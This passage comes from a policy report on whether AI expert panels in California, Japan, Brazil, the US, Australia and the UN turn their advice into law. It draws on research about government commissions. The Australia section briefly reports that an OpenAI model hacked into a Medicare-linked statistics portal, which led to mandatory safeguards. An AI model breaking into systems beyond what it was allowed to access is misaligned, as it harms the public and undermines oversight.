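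Most of the ingredients of SB 53 were available without the expert report. The whistleblower protections and the public computing cluster came from SB 1047. The safety frameworks came from the companies, and *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, describes SB 53 as codifying their voluntary commitments. Economic Security California Action, a co-sponsor of the bill, called the signing the conclusion of "a multi-year campaign of advocacy" in *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025). Newsom had written in his veto message for SB 1047 that "safety protocols must be adopted". California was therefore likely to pass some frontier AI law by 2026 or 2027 even without the report.

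The veto message also raises doubt about what the experts changed. Newsom had complained that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models and ignored whether companies used them in high-risk settings, and both are also true of SB 53. The main change was a lighter burden on companies, since SB 53 dropped the bans, mandatory audits and large penalties.

The experts may have convinced Governor Newsom that disclosure was the right first step, or he may have already wanted a lighter bill and used them to get one. The evidence fits both explanations. Either way, the group probably influenced what kind of law California got more than whether it got one. It also gave Newsom a respectable way to sign a frontier AI law exactly a year after vetoing one.

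### Japan: a law on the government's terms

Japan's government was considering a stricter law before its experts reported. In February 2024 the governing Liberal Democratic Party published a concept paper on AI regulation, and in May the Cabinet Office's AI strategy team published a white paper. Both recommended new rules for large foundation models, according to *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation*, Hiroki Habuka's analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

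The AI Strategy Council's study group on legislation started work that July. It met seven times and interviewed 15 researchers, business people and others, according to the Japanese Cabinet Office's *Overviews of Interim Report*. In February 2025 the group reported that "prompt legislation is necessary", but it rejected regulating only large models and preferred to rely on existing laws for each sector and voluntary action by companies. The new statute would strengthen the government's central leadership on AI and let officials collect information about serious incidents, without legal sanctions.

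The cabinet submitted a bill 24 days later, and parliament passed it on 28 May. The AI Promotion Act follows the interim report closely:

- The experts asked for a stronger leadership body, and the act creates an AI Strategy Headquarters, which the prime minister chairs and every cabinet minister joins.
- They asked for a national AI strategy, and the headquarters must write a Basic AI Plan.
- They asked for government guidelines in line with the Hiroshima Process, a set of voluntary G7 principles for developers of advanced AI, and the government must issue guidelines that match international standards.
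- They asked officials to investigate problems and advise companies, and the act gives the government that task.

Companies' only direct obligation is to "endeavor to cooperate" with the government's measures, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*. Japanese lawyers treat this as a duty of effort, which nobody can enforce. The act has no penalties, but Japanese news outlets have reported that officials could probably publicly name companies involved in serious infringements of people's rights, which may matter to firms that guard their reputation.

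No other body in the sample had its advice adopted so completely, but this is weak evidence that the advice had any influence. The Cabinet Office hosted the study group and summarised its findings. The cabinet submitted the bill 24 days after the report came out, so officials were probably drafting it while the experts were still completing their work. A 2024 white paper had already set the goal of making Japan the world's "most AI-friendly country", and the group's conclusions repeated that goal.

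CSIS gives several reasons why the government's position softened between the two reports. The risks of AI are complex, and nobody can yet assess the safety of advanced models well. In October 2024 the governing party lost its majority, which made an ambitious bill hard to pass. Donald Trump then returned to office in the United States and revoked Biden's executive order. Experts could have supplied the first reason, but the others are political.

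The council may have persuaded ministers not to regulate large developers, or it may have given them good arguments for a retreat they were already making. If the government had legislated in mid-2024, based on the ruling party's paper, Japan might now have binding duties for those developers. The study group did not cause the election result or the change of president, but it was working during the months when the stricter option lost support.

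### Brazil: a finished statute and one willing chamber

Brazil's jurists had the most direct mandate of the four. The Chamber of Deputies had passed a short AI bill in 2021 that consisted mostly of principles. Early in 2022, Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, appointed a commission of 18 legal experts to draft a replacement for that bill and two related ones. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge on Brazil's Superior Court of Justice, chaired the commission.

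The jurists delivered their draft in December 2022. It sorted AI systems by risk, gave people affected by automated decisions a right to an explanation and to human review, and proposed fines of up to 50 million reais or 2% of a company's turnover per violation. In May 2023 Pacheco introduced the draft under his own name as Bill 2338. No other body in the sample had so much of its wording in a bill.

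The Senate then took 19 months, until 10 December 2024, to pass the bill. A temporary Senate committee reworked the draft, and in the final negotiations senators removed social media recommendation systems from the list of high-risk uses.

The bill then went to the Chamber of Deputies, which had already passed a lighter bill of its own and had not asked for the jurists' version. The Chamber set up a special committee in 2025 and repeatedly postponed a vote, and Brazil still had no AI act in November 2026.

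The jurists wrote a draft bill so that legislators did not have to, but it still needed the votes of both chambers. The Senate, whose president had commissioned the jurists, passed the bill, and the Chamber has not. If the Chamber amends the text, the Senate will have to consider it again, so little of the 2022 draft may remain in any final law.

Of the four bodies, the jurists may still have had the greatest effect on content. Before their work, Brazil's leading AI bill listed principles and imposed few duties. The main bill since then has been very different, with risk categories, individual rights and fines, but it has not yet become law.

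### The US security commission: advice with a yearly vehicle

Congress created the NSCAI in the defence authorisation act that President Trump signed on 13 August 2018. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Defense Authorization Act Creates New Commission* (2018), the commission was to study how the United States could advance AI for national security, and Congress wanted a first report within six months. The initial report came out in July 2019, several months late.

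The NSCAI's commissioners timed their work to the legislative calendar. They published interim reports in November 2019 and October 2020, with quarterly memoranda in between. They explained in their *Final Report* that "waiting to deliver recommendations in a final report was not an option". In 2020 they testified to Congress that both the House and Senate versions of the next defence bill contained some of their proposals.

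Congress passes a defence authorisation act every year, so a recommendation that misses one act can go into the next. The act for fiscal 2021 became law on 1 January 2021 after Congress overrode a veto by Trump, whose objections had little to do with AI. The advice attached to it did not need a separate majority, because it was part of a 4,517-page bill that Congress was determined to pass.

The commission counted 19 of its recommendations in that act, according to *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021), an article in the AI newsletter The Batch. They included measuring recruits' aptitude for computational thinking, training personnel departments to recruit AI specialists, and paying for AI research outside the military. All of these are instructions or funds for the government itself.

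Members of Congress deserve some of the credit. Many of the act's AI provisions built on bills they had introduced earlier, according to Inside Global Tech's *Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act Signal the Importance of AI* (2021). The act also included the National AI Initiative Act, which required the creation of NAIAC.

Two members of the House, Jim Langevin and Elise Stefanik, had led the effort to create the commission and sat on the subcommittee that dealt with military technology. They worked some of the commission's recommendations into the fiscal 2021 act and planned to do the same with its final report, according to MeriTalk's *Reps. Langevin, Stefanik Incorporating AI Recommendations, Growing Workforce in FY 2022 NDAA*.

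For fiscal 2022, Langevin and Stefanik offered a package of 11 amendments based on the commission's work, and the House committee adopted it by voice vote, according to Vote Smart's *Langevin, Stefanik Amendments on Artificial Intelligence and National Security*. That vote does not mean all 11 reached the final text. One provision that did become law, section 247, requires the Secretary of Defense to report every year on the commission's recommendations for the department, according to SparkCognition Government Systems' *4 Key Takeaways from the Passage of the National Defense Authorization Act*, but the Pentagon need not follow them.

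The commission's own figure of 19 recommendations in the fiscal 2021 defence act is the best one to use, though it is still a body's count of its own success. The Batch's article gives a much larger number, stating that lawmakers enshrined the commission's recommendations in "over 190 laws" in 2021 alone. It credits a Wired story, Simonite's *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security—and Boosted Big Tech* (2021). Congress did not pass that many laws that year. It numbers its laws in order, and the defence act for fiscal 2022, which President Biden signed on 27 December 2021, was the 81st of the Congress that had convened in January. Even with the laws left over from the previous Congress, the total for the year falls well short of 190. Somebody may have counted individual provisions, or pending proposals, as laws.

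### What the four cases share

In every case, someone who could introduce a bill wanted the advice before the experts gave it. Wiener had already introduced SB 53, Japan's cabinet was preparing legislation, Pacheco intended to put the jurists' text before the Senate, and Langevin and Stefanik could use the next defence bill. Colorado's second panel similarly advised on an act that legislators had already passed and wanted to change. The British and Canadian councils had no such person waiting for a legal text.

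A sponsor who plans to legislate can choose experts and set a deadline to suit a bill, so some advice may have become law more because the sponsor already intended to legislate than because of what the experts wrote.

The weight of the duties also matters, and the three cases that produced law all place light burdens on companies. The NSCAI's recommendations were directed at federal departments. Japan's act calls for companies to cooperate. California's law allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation, but one such fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to be required to have a safety framework. Brazil's bill, which has not passed, would impose the heaviest duties of the four.

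Four cases are too few to prove that heavy duties prevent advice from becoming law, and the EU's AI Act imposes heavy duties and still passed. SB 53's history is better evidence because it allows a comparison within one bill. The duties that survived were mostly things the leading developers already did, such as publishing frameworks and describing their tests. Legislators dropped or weakened the parts that would have burdened companies more, including audits, larger penalties and public reports on internal use.

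None of the three enacted laws gives an official the power to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. The California legislature had voted to ban such releases in SB 1047, before the governor appointed any experts.

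## Do governments set up advisory bodies to postpone decisions?

Governor Newsom turned to his experts almost as soon as he had vetoed SB 1047. A cynic would say he mainly wanted political cover. On this account, a politician who faces a demand for a hard decision sets up a panel to relieve the pressure and show activity. The panel also gives the politician a good reason to wait, because people don't expect a law before the experts have reported. If governments appoint AI panels for this reason, it is unsurprising that few laws follow.

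The idea that governments set up advisory bodies to postpone decisions combines a claim about motives with a claim about effects. A government may fail to get the delay it wants, or may hold up a law for years without meaning to.

### What politicians want from a panel

Politicians often describe commissions as a way to postpone decisions. The political scientist Jordan Tama's *Terrorism and National Security Reform* recounts that in the 2008 US presidential campaign, Barack Obama mocked John McCain's proposal for a commission on the financial crisis as "the oldest Washington stunt in the book". Tama's *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels* (2011) reports that Herbert Hoover admitted in his memoirs that as president he had created commissions chiefly to keep his administration's gadflies busy.

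*Reflection in the Shadow of Blame* (2010), by the political scientist Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, is a statistical study of when British ministers under Margaret Thatcher, John Major and Tony Blair appointed inquiries into public crises. Short-term blame avoidance strongly influenced the decision, as did press attention and the government's popularity. But only about 7% of the issues in the study led to an inquiry, so ministers who avoided a decision usually did so without appointing a panel.

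These inquiries investigated past events such as disasters and scandals, and the study excluded bodies that advise on policy. A minister who may be blamed for a train crash has more to fear than one who wants advice on AI, so the British result supports the postponement explanation only by analogy.

### Whether appointing a panel relieves the pressure

British commentators call the tactic kicking the ball into the long grass. Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2007) tested whether it works in *Scything the grass*. He compared 18 events between 1984 and 2003 that led to a public inquiry with 22 that did not, despite newspaper calls for one. He counted the articles about each event in two broadsheets over four successive fortnights.

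Coverage fell steeply for events with and without an inquiry, and the difference in the rate of decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). Sulitzeanu-Kenan suggests that so many people credit inquiries with the fall because ministers tend to appoint them for the biggest stories, which lose the most coverage in the first few weeks whatever ministers do. His own early analysis showed the same apparent effect, which disappeared once he chose comparison events with similar initial coverage.

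The study covered only 40 events, so it could have missed a modest effect. It also tracked press coverage for only eight weeks, while an AI law takes years, and a minister may care less about headlines than about legislators who want to introduce a bill. But the result removes one of the main reasons for thinking that panels reliably bury an issue.

### Commissions that changed policy

The American evidence on whether governments appoint panels only to postpone decisions is mixed. Tama reports that in 1975 Thomas Wolanin traced the government's response to 99 US commissions and found that the president's administration or Congress had acted on an important recommendation from about half of them. If delay were the only purpose, governments would rarely act on the advice.

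Tama studied all 51 commissions on national security that reported between 1981 and the end of 2006. He counted only temporary panels that had no formal power, included at least one private citizen and had a deadline of no more than four years. These criteria excluded the commissions on closing military bases, whose lists have legal force.

He measured each commission's impact in two ways, according to *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16* (Holsti, Dahl and colleagues, 2012), a set of reviews with the author's reply. He checked whether the government adopted the main recommendations, wholly or in part, within two years. In interviews, he also asked 209 commission members, staff and officials to rate a commission's impact on policy from one (none) to five (very large). The median score was 2.95. The 9/11 Commission scored highest, at 4.61, and a 1992 commission on women in the armed forces scored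 lowest, at 1.33.

Three conditions went with greater impact, as Tama had predicted:

- **A crisis.** Tama calls a panel a "crisis commission" if politicians set it up in response to a disaster or government scandal, and an "agenda commission" if they set it up without one to advance a policy goal. A crisis makes the existing policy unpopular, and a commission can then offer a proposal for reformers to rally around.
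- **A sponsor in the executive branch.** Presidents and agencies appoint panels faster than Congress does, and their panels tend to be less polarised, so they can report while there is still pressure for change.
- **A narrow mandate.** Members find it easier to agree on a narrow question and to campaign for the answer afterwards.

Tama also argues that commissions get their influence more from political credibility than from expertise. Politicians listen because respected people from both parties agree, so unanimity helps. This matters for AI panels because their sponsors usually pick members for their expertise.

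Tama notes the irony that crisis commissions changed more than agenda commissions did. Politicians often create crisis commissions to deflect pressure and agenda commissions because they want a policy to change.

The best example is the Robb-Silberman Commission, which President George W. Bush created in 2004 after American inspectors failed to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Bush mainly wanted to defuse a scandal before an election, and the commission's mandate did not cover how the White House had used the intelligence. Its March 2005 report made 74 proposals. Bush then told agency heads to explain how they would carry out each one, and a White House adviser pressed those who resisted. Within a year the FBI had a national security branch, which its director had opposed, and the Justice Department had a national security division. A Justice Department official told Tama that the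 reforms "wouldn't have happened but for the commission". That describes the strongest degree of influence, and few AI panels have comparable testimony behind them.

A crisis doesn't guarantee that a commission will change policy. President Lyndon Johnson appointed the Kerner Commission after the riots of 1967, and its report, which sold more than two million copies, blamed white society for the conditions in black neighbourhoods. According to Tama, the report embarrassed Johnson and led to no significant change in policy. A commission can also succeed without meeting all three conditions, as the 9/11 Commission did, although Congress created it and gave it a broad mandate.

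### How easily a commission can count as a success

Erik Dahl, a reviewer in the roundtable, noted that Tama's definition of success "sets the bar rather low". Under it, a commission succeeds if it prompts a new law or policy, even if officials never carry the policy out or it does no good. Tama replied that a commission has usually disbanded before anyone implements its advice, and that persuading a government to adopt the advice is already remarkable for a body with no power. Both are right, but a reader who wants to know whether advice changes what companies do needs to know whether the policy was carried out and whether it worked.

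Loch Johnson, another reviewer, doubted the ratings. The number of interviews per commission ranged from two to twenty, with a median of six. The Bremer Commission on terrorism scored 3.08, even though the government adopted none of its main recommendations in the next year and a half. The Aspin-Brown Commission on intelligence scored lower, at 2.78, but Johnson thought it had led to several quiet reforms. He had worked for Aspin-Brown's chairman, so he was not a neutral judge, but the Bremer score looks too high.

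The political scientist Amy Zegart (2007) spent two years tracking every unclassified recommendation for reforming US intelligence made between 1991 and the attacks of 11 September 2001. Twelve studies by commissions, government bodies and think tanks produced 340 recommendations. Officials took no action on 268 of them (79%) and fully implemented 35 (10%), most of which called for further study.

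| Author | What the author counted | Test of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolanin | 99 US commissions | The government acted on an important recommendation | About half passed |
| Tama | 51 national security commissions | Adoption of the main recommendations within two years; interviewees' ratings | Median rating of 2.95 out of 5 |
| Zegart | 340 recommendations on intelligence | Full implementation before the attacks | 10% passed |

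These results conflict less than they seem to. The twelve studies Zegart examined averaged 28 recommendations, of which officials fully implemented about three. If one of those three was important, the panel would count as a success under Wolanin's test. Tama adds that there was no major intelligence crisis during the 1990s, and that Zegart required recommendations to be implemented while he required only that they be adopted.

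Officials implemented few of the recommendations in Zegart's data, and the most common kind they implemented was to seek more advice. This fits the postponement explanation well, but Zegart doesn't think officials were stalling. In her account, intelligence officials and elected lawmakers understood the threat and wanted reform, but could not get it done.

Governments sometimes adopt advice they first ignored, so an early assessment can understate an advisory body's influence. In January 2001 the Hart-Rudman Commission warned of a direct attack on American soil and proposed a homeland security agency, but the new administration largely ignored it. After the September 11 attacks, Senator Joseph Lieberman introduced a bill based on the proposal, and Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002.

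### Australia: two panels and a change of minister

The best evidence on postponement in AI comes from Australia, where a Senate order forced the government to release internal documents. Early in 2024 the government set up a temporary AI Expert Group of twelve people from law, ethics, technology, industry and universities. The group was to advise on testing, transparency and accountability, including options for mandatory guardrails on AI in high-risk settings, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Policy and regulatory environment*.

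That was a narrow mandate, and the work went quickly. In September 2024 the government published a proposals paper with ten guardrails and three ways to make them binding. It could adapt existing laws one by one, pass a framework law that amended them together, or pass a new AI act for the whole economy. The consultation closed on 4 October and drew about 300 submissions. Officials told Parliament that 84% of respondents from industry and civil society preferred one of the two more ambitious options. Respondents to a consultation are not a random sample, but these results gave ministers little basis for saying that business wanted no action.

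The industry minister, Ed Husic, also planned a permanent AI Advisory Body, which the government included in a A$21.6 million package in its 2024 budget. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reported from the released documents that by February 2025 the department had narrowed 275 applicants to twelve and Husic had asked them for paperwork. The twelve then heard nothing for six months.

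After Labor won re-election in May 2025, Tim Ayres replaced Husic. In August the department asked Ayres's office for permission to tell all the applicants that the body would not go ahead. An adviser approved telling only the twelve nominees. The department had spent 15 months and A$188,337 on the selection. In talking points for staff, it attributed the decision to the "rapidly evolving landscape of AI" and explained the long wait as the result of a rigorous search for candidates.

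The government also dropped the guardrails, and its National AI Plan of December 2025 relied on existing laws instead. The Productivity Commission, a government agency that advises on economic policy, had urged ministers to pause work on the guardrails and to make new AI laws only as a "last resort". It estimated that AI could add A$116 billion to the economy over a decade. The government announced an AI Safety Institute to test AI systems and look for gaps in regulation. Startup Daily reported that the institute would sit inside the industry department and receive A$29.9 million, and that the expert group had been wound up.

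The opposition's industry spokesman, Alex Hawke, blamed Labor's politics, complaining in *Labor Silences Business and Panders to Unions on AI* (2025) that the government had cut a forum for business while Ayres wanted unions at the "top table". His claim comes from a partisan press release and fits poorly with the government's decision to drop rules that would have burdened business.

The documents, as Information Age describes them, contain no plan to use the selection to put off a law. The 15 months, the silence towards the nominees and the prepared excuses look like deliberate delay, but the excuses date from after the decision to abandon the body. The guardrails also did not depend on the permanent body, since the temporary group had already given its advice and the proposals paper was out. A government that wanted only to delay would have had little reason to publish three routes to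 binding rules within months.

The change of minister is a better explanation. Husic had championed both the guardrails and the advisory body, and Ayres dropped the body within three months of taking over. But the change of minister doesn't explain everything. Husic had the list of nominees for about three months before losing the post and did not make the appointments, though an election was close. Albanese led the government throughout and could have kept the policy under a new minister. The Productivity Commission's advice gave ministers an expert argument for the opposite course, so the government was choosing between two sets of advisers. The evidence suggests that the government changed its mind rather than planned to stall, though the effect on Australian law was the same.

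### What an incident changed in Australia

In 2026 the Australian government changed its mind again. *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026) reports that in July Albanese spoke of a more interventionist approach to AI, citing national security and the speed of the technology. He did not yet know that in June an OpenAI model had hacked into a statistics portal linked to Medicare, the public health insurance system. OpenAI told the government in September by emailing a generic inbox that staff checked once a day, according to *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (The Straits Times, 2026).

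The government then ordered a rapid review, which made 18 recommendations. They included considering mandatory reports of misaligned behaviour or cyber incidents, and criminal penalties for the worst breaches of the rules. On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 and announced a regulator with the power to impose significant penalties on frontier AI companies, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). According to So, the government intends to add six standards to legislation it is already preparing. These partly overlap with the abandoned guardrails.

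| Subject | Guardrails proposed in September 2024 | Standards announced in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers and users of high-risk AI | Frontier AI companies operating in Australia |
| Governance | Publish an accountability process | Publish and maintain safety and security frameworks |
| Risk | Identify and reduce risks | Flag and reduce major risks from models |
| Security | Protect AI systems and manage data quality | Keep security controls through development and deployment |
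| Checks | Test models and certify compliance | Allow independent assessment of models |
| Incidents | No duty to tell the government | Tell the government about cybersecurity incidents |
| People affected by AI decisions | Human oversight, notice to users, a way to challenge outcomes | No equivalent |

The evidence does not show that the Australian expert group's advice, like the Hart-Rudman Commission's, went unused until an incident made it useful. By late 2026 the shared items were standard in frontier AI laws elsewhere, including California's, and the most prominent new duty, to report incidents, responds directly to the Medicare case.

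The rapid review fits Tama's theory better. It may not have been a commission by his definition, but it followed an incident, had a sponsor in the executive and a narrow task, and took about two months. The government accepted all its recommendations. But Albanese had become more willing to intervene before he heard of the Medicare incident, so the incident was not the only cause. The standards still need an act of parliament, so the review, like the 2024 group, has so far produced only a promise from the government.

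### How long a sponsor keeps listening

Australia's ministers dropped one advisory body before it had met, and Britain's closed two that had worked for years. The US government has closed many more, in fields far from AI. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Axes Expert Panels at Historic Clip, Defying Agency Advice* found in a government database that it terminated about 160 federal advisory committees, roughly 15% of the total, in the fiscal year that ended on 30 September 2025. President Biden, who was in office for the first three and a half months of that year, closed six of the 160. Since 1997, governments had closed an average of 39 committees a year and created 47 new ones. The Trump administration had created six.

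In almost a third of cases, the agency that ran the committee had recommended keeping it. The Transportation Department, for instance, wanted to keep a board on the dangers of lithium batteries in aircraft. Cost is unlikely to be the main reason for the closures. One committee, on fruit and vegetables, spent $81,000 in its last full year, mostly on travel.

Congress had created more than 580 of the committees, and agencies cannot abolish many of those on their own. But the legal mandates did not oblige anyone to use the committees. Some stopped meeting, and the Department of Homeland Security removed every member from about a dozen boards. NAIAC also still exists in law but has been largely inactive.

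The terminations count against the idea that governments keep panels mainly to delay decisions. A government that wanted to avoid regulating could have kept the committees and waited for their reports. White House officials in Trump's first term saw delay as a reason to get rid of panels, complaining that there were too many and that they dragged out the regulatory process. Brian Feinstein, a legal scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, told Bloomberg Law that the purge was puzzling because earlier conservative presidents had filled such boards with allies to counter career officials.

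### Where AI panels fall in Tama's scheme

Almost all of the sixteen AI bodies compared earlier are agenda panels. No disaster or government scandal led to the British councils, Singapore's council or the EU's expert group. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 created political pressure and probably helps explain the cluster of new bodies in 2023 and 2024, but it was neither a disaster nor a scandal. Tama's theory predicts that most such panels will change little, which matches the record. The theory's explanation is that laws are hard to change when nothing has gone visibly wrong, so it doesn't need to assume that anyone wanted delay.

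The other conditions fit the bodies less well. Eleven of the sixteen had a sponsor in the executive branch, which should have helped them, but most still produced no binding rule. The distinction between president and Congress may also mean little in Britain or Canada, where ministers usually control what parliament passes. Half of the sixteen are standing councils, which Tama did not study.

Two panels did better than Tama's theory predicts. The NSCAI was an agenda commission with a congressional sponsor and a broad subject, so it had none of the three advantages, yet Congress wrote many of its recommendations into law. California's working group also began without a disaster, but Newsom had just vetoed a popular bill and needed to respond to its supporters. Tama describes a crisis as a moment of heightened political pressure, and he uses disasters and scandals to identify one only because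 pressure is hard to measure. By that description, Newsom's panel looks more like a crisis commission, and it raises the same suspicion that its sponsor wanted to deflect criticism.

Tama's successes also differ from AI regulation because the Robb-Silberman reforms, the Department of Homeland Security and the NSCAI's provisions all reorganised or instructed the government itself. Tama notes that reform is easier when it does not directly affect most people's lives. A duty on AI companies creates opponents with money and lawyers. Even Wolanin's figure of about half may therefore be too optimistic a benchmark for panels that recommend rules for industry.

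Postponement is a plausible motive in some of the AI cases, but it explains little of the overall record. Most of the sixteen bodies reported quickly, so a government that set one up to delay a decision did not gain much time. In Singapore, and for much of the period in Britain, ministers were not trying to pass a general AI law, so they had no decision on one to postpone. Japan is the most plausible case of useful delay, but its government did not control the political events that weakened the stricter option.

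## How much does the mandate decide?

Singapore's ministers asked their council for voluntary guidance and got it. Britain's ministers did not ask the AI Council about rules for companies that build AI. Perhaps few advisory bodies produce binding rules because few sponsors ask for any. If so, the mandate largely determines the result before the members first meet, either because the law gives them no power to decide or because their sponsor asked for something that cannot be turned into a rule.

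All advisory bodies have limited legal power, whatever their sponsors want from them. Their assigned tasks differ, so those tasks are more likely to explain why some advice becomes law and most does not.

### The legal limit on advisory bodies

The Federal Advisory Committee Act limits the role of US federal advisory committees. Congress passed it in 1972 because people saw the government's committees as duplicative, inefficient and poorly supervised, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committees*. Unless a statute or presidential directive provides otherwise, agencies may use the committees "solely for advisory functions", and only the president or a federal officer may decide what to do about the matters on which a committee reports (U.S. Code, title 5, *Government Organization and Employees*, chapter 10, 2024).

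The act also gives the sponsor a good deal of control over a committee's work. A committee cannot meet until it has a charter stating its objectives, its scope, the official it reports to and the time it needs. A federal officer must chair or attend every meeting and may adjourn it. That officer also approves the agenda, except for committees that advise the president. A committee expires after two years unless its sponsor renews it or Congress has set a different term. President Biden's renewal order of September 2023 covered more than 30 committees, while President Trump's order two years later covered 21, according to the Federal Register (2025).

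The main reason for such limits is democratic accountability. Voters cannot remove a committee member as they can a president or a legislator, and the member may also work for a company that a new rule would bind. The act requires Congress to seek a fair balance of viewpoints on committees and to guard their advice against undue influence from special interests and from the appointing authority. These safeguards are reasonable for advice, but they would be weak if committees could impose duties on the public.

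One provision helps the experts. Within a year of receiving a public report from a committee that advises the president, the president or a delegate must send Congress "either proposals for action or reasons for inaction". This is the weaker kind of legal trigger, since it only obliges the government to respond. The provision's wording seems to cover NAIAC, but it sets no penalty for silence.

The act does not apply to state bodies such as California's working group, or to bodies abroad, but they cannot make rules either, and nor could any of the sixteen bodies compared earlier. California's experts had no more formal power than Britain's AI Council, yet a law followed the Californian report and none followed the British one, so the legal limit cannot explain the difference. Legislators can also loosen the limit, as the EU did when it allowed a scientific panel to issue formal alerts about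 AI models.

### A recommendation that produced another panel

The UN High-Level Advisory Body on AI did get a recommendation adopted. Its members spent nearly a year mapping gaps in international discussions of AI and concluded that those discussions needed a scientific basis. Minkara (2026), writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, calls the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI the "direct product" of that recommendation.

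Governments acted fairly quickly. In September 2024, the month the High-Level Advisory Body reported, the General Assembly agreed to create the scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Talks on the terms began on 17 January 2025, and member states had read through a full draft five times by 12 May, according to the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*. The General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote on 26 August 2025. The panel's 40 members started their terms in February 2026 and released their preliminary report on 1 July.

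The resolution limits the panel to synthesising existing research, and military uses are outside its remit. A June 2025 draft published by the United Nations (2025) already included the rule against prescribing policy.

The High-Level Advisory Body could recommend new institutions, but the one created on its recommendation is not allowed to recommend policies. By the usual measure, creating that institution counts as successful uptake of the advice. But 33 months after the Secretary-General announced the first body, the result was a second body with a narrower mandate and a report that proposes no rules.

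The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems, and that the institutions needed for independent assessment of AI are "embryonic". Before either finding could bind a company, somebody would have to decide which developers to cover, what they must do, who checks and what happens if they fail. California's SB 53 answers all of these questions, but the panel's mandate keeps the panel from answering any of them. Its report comes close to policy advice in places, such as where it calls for investment and policies to widen access to AI, but those passages ask governments to spend money and do not propose duties for developers.

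The panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, chose not to make policy recommendations. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports their argument that recommendations would politicise the panel's role as a source of evidence. The argument is serious, because the panel serves 193 states that disagree about how to regulate AI, and a government that dislikes a proposal may reject the evidence along with it. Even the existing mandate, which gave the panel no authority over anyone, met resistance. When the UN was choosing the members, a speaker for the Trump administration said the United States would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" under authoritarian influence, according to Inquirer Plus. A mandate to draft rules would presumably have met stronger opposition.

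The restraint also limits how the panel can respond to the "evidence dilemma" its report describes, in which policymakers need evidence to act but may get it too late. Deciding how much risk to accept before the evidence is clear is a policy judgement, which the panel is not allowed to make. Its members can tell governments that waiting is dangerous, but they cannot propose interim rules.

### What governments did with the findings in Geneva

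UN Secretary-General Guterres said on 1 July, in his *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), that the first Global Dialogue would begin to "turn science into shared action". The Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, drew more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The programme gave the panel an hour on the opening morning to present its report, according to the timetable in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Government speeches and sessions on four themes followed.

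The formal product was a summary by the two co-chairs of the Dialogue, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, which came out in September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which they saw views converging:

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that governments weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions decide which countries benefit, so they need investment and cooperation.
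- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

The second and third areas match findings in the panel's report. None of the four mentions testing models, keeping control of autonomous systems or any duty on developers, although the panel had warned that risk management lags behind what the systems can do. The omission fits what governments had asked for. The organisers received over 1,500 written submissions before the meeting. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, according to Tanner and colleagues, while most other groups ranked safety first.

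Tanner and colleagues also summarise a discussion among policy specialists later that month, without naming the speakers. Several thought the panel's report had extended the UN's account of AI beyond capacity-building to safety and security. Others found the Geneva discussions abstract and the way forward unclear. At best the report shaped the debate, the weakest degree of influence.

A bolder report might not have changed much, because the Dialogue also has a narrow mandate. Under resolution 79/325, participants discuss cooperation and share lessons, and the co-chairs write a summary. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, point out that the UN has no legal authority to turn these talks into enforceable commitments. They also complain that the panel's report and the Dialogue seldom identified who was responsible for the harms they discussed. The mandate doesn't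 explain this, since nothing in the resolution forbids the panel to name companies or governments.

Aneja and Gupta treat the United States as absent from Geneva. Tanner and colleagues report that it took part at working level and that a White House adviser spoke in favour of adoption and growth. Either way, the country with most of the world's leading AI developers gave no sign of wanting common rules.

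The next Dialogue, on 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York, has a slightly stronger task. Its co-chairs, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must hold talks among governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance. Such understandings are still soft law. They will feed into a UN review in September 2027, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The review may also decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue.

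### Findings that other people turned into rules

Bengio had already led a body with a similar restriction. At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, 30 nations commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* to summarize research on the risks of advanced AI without making policy recommendations. An interim version appeared in May 2024, and DSIT's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024) calls it a synthesis of existing research. The first full report, by 96 experts, came out on 29 January 2025, and an update on new capabilities came out that October.

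The *International AI Safety Report* may nevertheless have influenced legislation. Participants in the July 2026 discussion said that the incident-reporting provisions of SB 53 drew on both that report and the California working group's report. They also said that the international report's categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk appear in Chinese AI law and guide later work on tracking risks.

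Both claims come from unnamed speakers, so they deserve caution. The three sets of Chinese rules described earlier all predate the first version of the report, so the claim about China can only be true of later measures. The California working group's link to the law is far better documented.

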